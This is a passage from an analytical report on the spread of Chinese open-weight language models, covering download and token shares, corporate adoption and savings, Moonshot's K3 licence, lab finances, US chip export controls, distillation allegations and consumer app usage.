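Derived models are even more concentrated. Lambert and Brand counted models labelled by their makers as based on one of the 1,500, excluding simple repackagings and models with five downloads or fewer. Chinese models were the base for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent in February 2026, so China's lead on this measure is almost entirely Qwen's. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and other Chinese models together accounted for about one percent.

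Hugging Face's own figures, quoted in DSHR (2026), put China's share of generative-model downloads at 41.4 percent, 5 percentage points above the American share. Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals show a wider lead, with 56 percent for China and 35 percent for the United States. The two counts probably differ because "generative models" also covers systems that make images, video or sound, while Lambert and Brand track only prominent language models.

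### Why a download is not a user

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download. A software team whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day therefore adds 1,500 downloads a month but no customers, while a host that copies K3 once and rents it to a thousand companies adds only one download.

Counting downloads favors small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, while K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

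Lambert and Brand respond that other data show the same trend, which is true when comparing countries. Among open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. For individual companies, the measures give very different results. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, but barely registered in download counts. Qwen, the most downloaded family, received only 3 percent of American companies' spending on open models in Menlo's survey, while Kimi received 61 percent. A company can run a small Qwen model on hardware it already owns, so much of Qwen's use involves no payment for model access.

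Lambert and Brand also score each model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days and Kimi K2.5 about 9.6 after 90, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American developers have fewer popular open models, but their best ones are downloaded as fast as any Chinese model of their size.

### What companies do with the models

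The simplest change a company can make is to switch its default model. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, writes that the company moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to DeepSeek V4 Flash and saved about 90 percent on that traffic. Lindy still uses Sonnet when a user chooses it or a task needs a more capable model. Press reports described a larger change, saying that Lindy had dropped Claude entirely and cut its costs by 95 percent.

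The switch took far more work than changing a setting. Lindy replayed real tasks on several candidate models and found that a model's score could depend on which host ran it. Kimi K2.5 passed these tests but failed with real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. After choosing V4 Flash, Lindy tuned its instructions to suit the model, tried it on a few users, and then watched for weeks to see whether people used the product less.

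Coinbase's switch was also more tentative than many reports suggested. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company was "experimenting with defaulting" to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, according to Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. This was one of five cost-saving measures, so the Chinese models don't account for all of the halving of Coinbase's bill. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* notes that engineers can still pick any model.

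Other companies divide work between Chinese and American models. The delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6 and the hardest to Claude Fable, according to Exame's *Empresas trocam ChatGPT e Claude por modelos chineses de IA* (2026). DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said the combination worked much better, and cost less, than using American frontier models alone.

A company with valuable data can go further and post-train a model, which means giving the finished model additional training on the company's own kind of work. Harvey used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It built its newest model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, and says Tenet beats K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, Nolan reports. Thomson Reuters similarly built Thomson-1, its model for document review, on Qwen.

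Harvey published clearer numbers for an earlier experiment with Kimi K2.6, quoted by Tunguz, in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*. Post-training raised the share of 100 legal tasks that Kimi completed in full from 11 to 15 percent, compared with 14 percent for Claude Opus. A one-task difference is too small to show which model is better, and both failed to complete most tasks in full. But the run cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus, or about $5.60 and $68 per completed task.

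Few AI developers do post-training yet. According to 观察者网's report on Menlo's survey, 10 percent do, up from 6 percent in 2025, and 91 percent of them rely on outside partners.

Cursor post-trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to make Composer 2, a coding model that it sells to other companies. The American host Fireworks supplied computing for part of the training. Spending data probably miss this kind of adoption more often than any other kind.

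A company can run an open-weight model on computers it controls. Hugging Face did so to analyse the attack on its systems. 凤凰网 reports that Coinbase does too, although Armstrong mentioned only an internal gateway, which could send requests to models hosted elsewhere. Siemens uses models from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside American and French ones, and Exame reports that companies like Siemens chose these models partly because they are easy to run in-house. Gergely reports that Pinterest post-trains open models inside its own cloud environment.

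| Company | Model | Reported saving | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 90% on the traffic moved | its engineer |
| Coinbase | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, plus other measures | about half of AI spending | its chief executive |
| Harvey | post-trained Kimi K2.6 | 91% on a 100-task test | the company |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | "up to 10x more efficient" than similar models | the company |
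| Pinterest | unnamed open models | more than 92% per transaction | its chief executive |

Every figure comes from the buyer, and companies whose trials failed have less reason to publish their results. Most of the comparisons are with expensive American models, not the cheap ones that OpenAI and Google now sell.

The common claim that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese models is even weaker. People who make it usually cite a paper by Luong, who attributes the figure to a rough estimate by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

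### Who gets paid

Lindy now pays Atlas Cloud, an American company with its computers in the United States, to host DeepSeek's model, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. DeepSeek therefore gained a well-known user but no revenue. Lindy also has little loyalty to DeepSeek, since its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices.

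With K3, Moonshot is trying to make money from the companies that host its model. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for K2, released in July 2025, only required large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence adds a rule for any company in the business of "Model as a Service", which Moonshot AI defines as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

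The $20 million covers all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3, so almost every established host exceeds it. Most other users can avoid the rule:

- A company can use K3 internally if it doesn't make the model or its output available to outsiders.
- A product for end users can have K3 built into particular features, which probably covers a legal assistant like Harvey's.
- A marketplace can pass requests to models that others host, as OpenRouter does.
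- Anyone can use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified hosts.

Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must still prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Customers of certified hosts are exempt from this requirement too, which gives owners of large products a reason to choose a host that has a deal with Moonshot.

Renting a model can also come with fewer rights than downloading it. Databricks calls the Kimi models it offers "proprietary" and forbids customers to use them or their output to build anything that competes with them, a restriction that K3's public licence does not include.

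The licence doesn't set a fee. Moonshot has asked the big American clouds for up to 30 percent, but Nolan describes the talks as early, with the split, access to data and how to audit token counts all unsettled. If the roughly $2.8 billion a year that American companies may be spending on Kimi all went to hosts paying 30 percent, Moonshot would receive about $840 million a year. The real sum would be smaller, because the new rule doesn't cover older Kimi models and some customers already buy directly from Moonshot. Interconnected also points out that Washington could block signed contracts more easily than a free download.

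Even if Moonshot gets its fee, most of the money will stay with the companies that run the models and the chipmakers that supply them. 凤凰网 names cloud companies, chipmakers (above all Nvidia) and the consultants who install AI systems as the main winners. It compares open models with Linux, a free operating system that made money for cloud providers and the software company Red Hat.

### Revenue, losses and subsidies

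The three best-known independent labs are growing fast from a low base:

| Company | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | annual rate above $1 billion in August 2026 | not reported |
| DeepSeek | 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), January–July 2026 | loss of 715 million yuan |
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan, first half of 2026 | loss of 2.07 billion yuan |

DeepSeek lost about 1.5 yuan for each yuan of revenue, and Z.ai lost about 2.2. DeepSeek's revenue has risen sharply since July, so its finances may be quite different now.

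Losses like these make it easy to claim that Chinese prices are subsidised, but DeepSeek's accounts suggest that it does not sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. Before it raised prices in August, its API gross margin was 82.9 percent, meaning that each dollar of API sales cost about 17 cents to deliver. That margin also contradicts an insider's claim in June that DeepSeek charged little more than the cost of electricity.

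Independent hosts' prices are a useful check on whether DeepSeek sells at a loss, because they don't depend on DeepSeek's accounting. Doubleword sold V4 Flash for less than DeepSeek did, and a host has no reason to keep losing money to help a Chinese lab.

DeepSeek's gross margin across the whole company was only 44.6 percent, probably because its free chatbot costs a lot to run and brings in little. That left a gross profit of about 212 million yuan. Since DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan, it must have spent roughly 930 million, nearly twice its revenue, on everything else, such as research and staff. Investors cover the loss. The price of a DeepSeek token therefore pays for running the model but not for developing the next one. A host such as Atlas Cloud benefits from DeepSeek's research without paying for it.

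The Chinese state also helps make AI cheaper. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and that Beijing subsidises customers' use of models. This support lowers costs in China but not for a host in the United States, so it can't explain why Lindy's bill fell by 90 percent.

### Whether the models can win while their makers earn little

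Low earnings don't stop a model from spreading once its weights are public, because hosts and users can keep running it even if its maker goes bankrupt. Low earnings do threaten the maker's later models. A lab that can't pay for training will fall behind, and its users can leave as easily as Lindy left Anthropic.

Meta's Llama shows how quickly an open model can lose its lead. Llama was the base for 44 percent of new derived models in August 2024 and had 37 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. The next version, Llama 4, disappointed developers, and by August 2025 Llama's token share was zero. In April 2026 Meta released its first fully closed model, though it has since published open ones again. Meta had far more money than Moonshot or Z.ai, so money alone doesn't keep an open model in the lead.

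DeepSeek doesn't look close to running out of money. It is trying to raise 50 billion yuan, which would cover its losses for about 40 years at the rate of early 2026. Its training costs will probably rise, but DeepSeek currently depends more on investors' patience than on profits. Alibaba can use Qwen to sell cloud computing. Z.ai is in the weakest position of the three because its losses are larger and other hosts already serve most of its GLM-5 traffic on OpenRouter.

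Chinese models can therefore win a large share of use for several years while their makers earn little. The difference between use and earnings matters to the investors XTB was writing for. Much of the gain from a free model goes to the companies that use it, such as the American companies Lindy, Harvey and Cursor, and to the hosts that run it.

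## Self-reliance under US export limits

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Some people who believe China is winning argue that these limits helped Chinese labs win users. They say the shortage of chips forced the labs to make their models efficient, let other companies run them, and rely on Chinese technology, all of which attracted users. Demarais and the Global Times' analysts make versions of this argument. Another analyst, Alvin Graylin, told DW that the American curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient".

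The argument works only if the shortage caused the efficiency, if the labs now depend less on American technology, and if they have enough computing power to keep the users they win. The evidence is mixed on the first condition and mostly unfavourable on the other two.

### From buying chips to renting them

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad export controls on China's semiconductor and advanced computing industries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the H800 for Chinese buyers, a weakened version of its H100 chip that stayed within the limits. In October 2023, BIS changed its technical test so that such chips no longer passed. In December 2024, it restricted high-bandwidth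 memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its limits. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, another chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In May 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to require export licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

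Throughout this period, Chinese companies could apparently rent time on chips they weren't allowed to buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Since November 19, 2026, a rule aimed at this trade has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than about 750 H100s. The limit also covers companies that rent through an intermediary or spread the work over linked data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already rented to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get licences.

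The rule's legal basis is unsettled. BIS previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and supported a bill that would have given it power over such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its 2023 rules already covered those sales.

China's policy of self-reliance, which means building AI on its own chips, software and models, is older than the American controls. Luong traces the aim of depending less on foreign technology to at least the 2017 AI plan. In August 2025 the government added a programme called AI+, whose central goal is widespread use of AI. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

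Some of China's self-reliance policies make its chip shortage worse. China blocks imports of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Chinese labs that want the best chips therefore face restrictions from both governments. China has also discouraged companies from using the H20, which the US allows them to buy.

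### How far scarcity explains efficiency

K3's design suits a lab that has to get a lot out of each chip. Besides using sparse experts, compact attention and four-bit weights, the model compresses each token to half its usual width before sending it to the experts, so the chips have less data to exchange. Moonshot AI's training software gives every chip the same amount of work so that none has to wait. In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total that the next layer receives. K3's layers can draw selectively on earlier parts of the model, and K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks to limit the computing resources this takes.

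Moonshot AI says K3's methods together improve "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2, its model of July 2025. On the usual reading, they reach a given level of ability with about 40 percent of the computing that K2's methods would need. Moonshot used the gain to build a much larger model, so K3 did not necessarily need less computing than K2. K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token, compared with K2's 32.6 billion, so each token of training text took roughly 3.2 times as much computation.

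Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A Moonshot employee had earlier told Reddit users that American rivals "outnumbered" the company in high-end chips, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee also confirmed that Moonshot had trained K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, on H800s.

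But labs with plenty of chips want efficiency too. OpenAI has far more computing power than Moonshot and still worked to cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6. Chinese labs also didn't invent all the methods they use. Luong points out that DeepSeek popularised large mixtures of experts in open models but didn't invent the technique, which leading labs in both countries now use. K3's attention method builds on Mamba-2 and Gated Delta Networks, which came largely from researchers in the United States.

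Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain also took a year. Attributing it to the chip shortage would require showing that American labs improved less over the same year, but they don't publish comparable figures. Scarcity probably led Chinese labs to put more of their research into efficiency, but they would have found some of the gains anyway.

Popular accounts also exaggerate how cheaply Chinese labs train models. The best-known figure is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model on H800 chips. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told a congressional committee that the figure covers only the final successful run, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. It leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of serving users.

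### The chips behind Kimi and DeepSeek

Moonshot's launch announcement does not name the chips that trained K3, but the available reports all indicate that they were Nvidia's. OODA Loop reports that three people familiar with the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because no single one had enough Blackwells.

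Bloomberg reported that, under a separate arrangement, Alibaba supplied Moonshot with 20,000 Nvidia chips. Several sources identified them as H200s. The Next Web notes that Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the arrangement. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors, and some of its staff were reportedly disappointed that K3 then beat their own Qwen models.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, alleges that Moonshot acquired servers containing GB300s, a Blackwell product, and used others in Thailand. Buying the servers would break American rules. Renting chips in Thailand was generally thought to be legal when Moonshot trained K3. A person familiar with the company confirmed to Bloomberg that Moonshot could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it rented or bought them.

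Moonshot kept seeking Nvidia chips after K3 came out. In August it signed contracts to rent 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, according to filings found by Bloomberg and described in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. Moonshot would be unlikely to accept that price if it had a good Chinese alternative.

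DeepSeek has moved further towards Chinese chips, though mainly for serving its models. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, says that DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the bans, while Alibaba and ByteDance trained in Southeast Asia. It also says that Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. In February 2026, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but wouldn't explain how the government knew, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026).

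On December 1, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The system already handles large-scale user traffic, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. V4.1 Flash is the most-used model on OpenRouter, so this is good evidence that Chinese chips can run a popular model commercially.

DeepSeek's data also show that Huawei's Ascend chip trails a rival. At off-peak prices, an Ascend card earns about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, or 37 percent of what the unnamed rival chip earns, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as a Blackwell-class Nvidia chip. Users typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer on the Ascend, compared with 205 on the rival. The Ascend could still be good value if it costs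 much less to buy and run, but DeepSeek did not publish those costs.

The Ascend is better at serving models than its arithmetic speed suggests. The Ascend 950DT has about 17 percent of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200 but half its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Generating an answer token by token depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The Ascend is much less competitive at training, which depends more on arithmetic.

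Epoch AI, a research group, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. In at least one reported exception, the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026).

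| Model and use | Chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, training | Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, training | Nvidia H800 | Moonshot employee |
| Kimi K3, training | Nvidia, including Blackwell | unnamed sources and the US government |
| Kimi K3, serving | largely Nvidia H20 | unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, serving | Huawei Ascend 950 and Nvidia Blackwell | DeepSeek |
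| LongCat 2.0, training | Chinese chips | Meituan |

China as a whole remains dependent too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that the computing available to China would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent on American-designed chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that rented foreign capacity was to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, accounting for more than 40 percent of the total increase. The forecast predates the November rule, which could block much of that growth.

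According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, DeepSeek plans to build a one-gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and is developing its own chip to reduce its reliance on both Nvidia and Huawei.

### Learning from American models

Chinese labs may also depend on the American models they compete with. In distillation, a lab collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that this saves a Chinese lab's scarce computing power because American servers generate the data.

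Kratsios alleges that Moonshot developed K3 through covert, large-scale distillation of Anthropic's models, but The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. Anthropic made more specific claims in September, when it said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any distillation improved their models.

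Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations entirely unfounded. Its commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English. At least one example supports the ministry's claim. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic accuses Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to access Claude.

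Later reporting makes Moonshot's denial harder to accept. People familiar with the companies told Reuters in November that better safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If these anonymous accounts are right, both companies relied on distillation enough for the safeguards to delay them.

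The Institute for Progress, which campaigns for tighter export controls, calculates that American models should be about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones because the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Better Chinese methods could also explain some of the difference, and the estimate doesn't separate their effect from that of distillation.

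If distillation did contribute a large share, chip limits helped Chinese labs less than the causal argument implies. Their development costs would be low partly because they benefited from American labs' spending, and that saving would last only as long as they could access American models.

### Too few chips to serve and improve

Chip shortages have repeatedly kept Chinese labs from serving the users they attracted. When Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, the service became so slow that the company acknowledged the complaints on X within days. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that year to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, K3's popularity forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of launch. Moonshot couldn't quickly switch to Chinese hardware because the large servers that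 such models need took up to six months to be delivered.

Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, provides as much computing as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The comparison covers only two sites, but the ratio is close to the institute's estimate of a sixteenfold national gap in training computing.

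China has enough electricity for much larger sites but lacks chips, and high-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in making them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would put Huawei's computing output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplies, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

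The shortage could also slow the release of new models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. That could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

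A slower release pace would matter because a model keeps falling further behind until its maker replaces it. Suppose each new Kimi matches a closed model that is three months old, as K3 roughly did on Raschka's measure. Just before the next release, Kimi would be nine months behind if releases came every six months, and fifteen months behind if they came every twelve. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would narrow the gap between releases, but they also need computing power.

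Moonshot's forecast describes the worst case, which the new rule may not cause. BIS could grant licences, European operators might offer capacity below the threshold, and Moonshot can still use chips in China. DeepSeek also shows that a lab can grow quickly despite the shortage. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek's systems were processing 155 trillion tokens a day by early December. But V4.1 Flash is a small, cheap model, and serving it at that scale is much easier than training and serving a successor to K3.

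### Why scarcity favours open weights

As Mint points out, a lab without enough chips can also get round the hardware bans by letting other companies host its model, because an American host can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek can't. The November rule probably still allows this. It covers computing that a data centre provides to or for a Chinese company, and a host such as Atlas Cloud that runs DeepSeek's model for its own American customers is not renting chips to DeepSeek.

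The chip shortage made openness more attractive to labs, but they already had other reasons for it. Chinese policy favoured open-source software five years before the first broad chip controls, and Meta released Llama openly without being short of chips. A shortage doesn't always lead to openness either, since Alibaba faces the same American controls as Moonshot but has kept some of its best models closed.

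Openness also doesn't make up for the missing chips. Hosts keep much of the revenue, so the lab has less money to rent chips at several times the American price. It also has to divide the chips it has between serving paying customers and training its next model. DeepSeek responded to excess demand in August by raising its prices, giving up part of the cost advantage that had attracted users.

The Chinese government could also limit the open release of models. In August, officials were reportedly discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to let foreign users download model weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Blocking these downloads would cut Chinese labs off from the foreign chips that now run their models.

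The export controls China proposed on October 16 are milder. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

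K3's weights are already public, so the draft shouldn't affect companies that use them. Moonshot could need government approval before publishing the weights of a future model such as K4, even if the process were simple. Putting a closed model on rented chips abroad could become even harder, because a Chinese lab might need a licence from Beijing for the model and the data centre might need one from Washington for the chips.

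## Consumers, other countries and China's own economy

Low token prices can attract developers and companies, but most ordinary users pay nothing to use AI through an app or website, so China's advantage with developers doesn't automatically extend to consumers.

### Consumer apps

XTB conceded that American companies lead in consumer apps. Its Sensor Tower figures show that American assistant apps at one point passed about 200 million downloads a month outside China. DeepSeek's app reached about 25 million in January 2025, an exceptional month because its R1 model made the company famous. The figures come from different months, so they don't give a market share.

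Figures for all of 2025 show a similar gap. AppTweak's *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025* counts 845 million downloads of ChatGPT and 305 million of Gemini, compared with 111 million of DeepSeek and 76 million of Dola, the app that ByteDance offers abroad. Together, the two American apps had about six times as many downloads as the two Chinese ones.

People may install an app and never open it, so time spent is a better measure, and DeepSeek does well by it. Sensor Tower reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, though that total doesn't show DeepSeek's share. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users by June. In March its share of all assistant users, on phones and the web, fell below half for the first time, but Sensor Tower says the rivals that gained were Gemini and Claude.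 Consumers who left ChatGPT, or used it less, seem mostly to have chosen other American products.

DeepSeek's tokens cost a fraction of OpenAI's, but the difference matters little to these users because they can use the apps for free. About 98 percent of ChatGPT's users are on the free plan, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study by the American research institute RAND. The other leading assistants in both countries also have free versions.

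The companies do notice, because they pay for the computing. Cheap tokens help them afford millions of free users but don't attract those users. Features that people can show their friends seem to be better at attracting them. In April 2025, pictures made with ChatGPT in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli spread across South Korean social media. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits them with bringing in millions of first-time users, many of whom then tried other features. Gemini's downloads also jumped after its image-editing tool went viral.

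*State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot, search and assistant growth* explains that people in China get apps mainly from stores run by Chinese companies. Chinese apps dominate there. TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) gives ByteDance's Doubao 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These add up to more than the 499 million in the title because many people use more than one app. Kimi was not in this top group, but the count predates K3.

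### Web visits from 135 countries

The RAND study is the most detailed comparison of how much American and Chinese chatbots are used abroad. Wang and Siler-Evans used Similarweb's estimates of monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese services between April 2024 and August 2025. The company measures web traffic through a sample of devices around the world.

Chinese chatbots had about 3 percent of visits before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and 13 percent two months later. By August their share had fallen to about 6 percent, while American services had 93 percent. Visits to American sites kept growing during DeepSeek's surge, so most of the new Chinese traffic was additional use, not traffic taken from American sites. Total visits more than tripled over the period, from 2.4 billion to 8.2 billion a month.

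Web visits miss three kinds of use:

- **Models that people run on their own computers.** Most leading American models are closed, so this gap hides more Chinese use than American use. Wang and Siler-Evans cite a blog post on Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, in which the two countries were roughly equal.
- **Phone apps.** The study's totals include visits from China, but they miss the hundreds of millions of people there who use apps such as Doubao.
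- **API use**, which covers most of the developers and companies that XTB wrote about.

The 93 percent figure therefore describes people who visit chatbot websites, and overstates the American share of all AI use. It is also old. When the study ended, eleven months before K3 came out, Chinese models had only about 16 percent of tokens on OpenRouter. They now dominate that marketplace, but the consumer data from early 2026 show no similar shift.

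### Developing countries

People who think China is winning often expect its models to do best in poorer countries, because the models are cheap and work in local languages. JPMorganChase, for instance, says China's strategy includes gaining influence by being the preferred supplier of infrastructure across much of the developing world.

Chinese chatbots gained more in poorer countries after R1. Their share of visits rose from 5 to 35 percent in Yemen and from 0.4 to 4.4 percent in the United States, and it exceeded a fifth in 11 countries. But income accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries, the square of the −0.25 correlation that Wang and Siler-Evans found between a country's income per person and its Chinese share.

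Microsoft's data suggest a different explanation, which is limited access to alternatives. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, all countries where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

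DeepSeek can have a high market share in a country where few people use it. Only 8.4 percent of working-age people in Belarus used generative AI. If Microsoft's 56 percent figure for DeepSeek's share there refers to users, fewer than 5 percent of working-age Belarusians used DeepSeek. The same calculation gives about 3 percent in both Cuba and Russia.

Cost probably helped DeepSeek. Microsoft notes that its chatbot is completely free, while some features of Western services require a credit card. But the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are also free, so cost can't explain why DeepSeek does so much better in Belarus than in Poland.

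The evidence on language favours American models at least as much as Chinese ones. Wang and Siler-Evans collected the makers' own counts of the languages their models supported in July 2025. The count was 119 for Qwen3, 111 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 102 for DeepSeek R1, but only 10 for Kimi K2. These counts don't measure how well a model writes in each language.

South Korea offers a better test. ChatGPT's original free model scored 16 on a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Over the same period, South Koreans took up AI faster than people in almost any other country. By March 2026, 37 percent of them used it, up from 26 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Government promotion and the spread of Ghibli-style AI images contributed along with the models'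 better Korean, but an American product benefited most.

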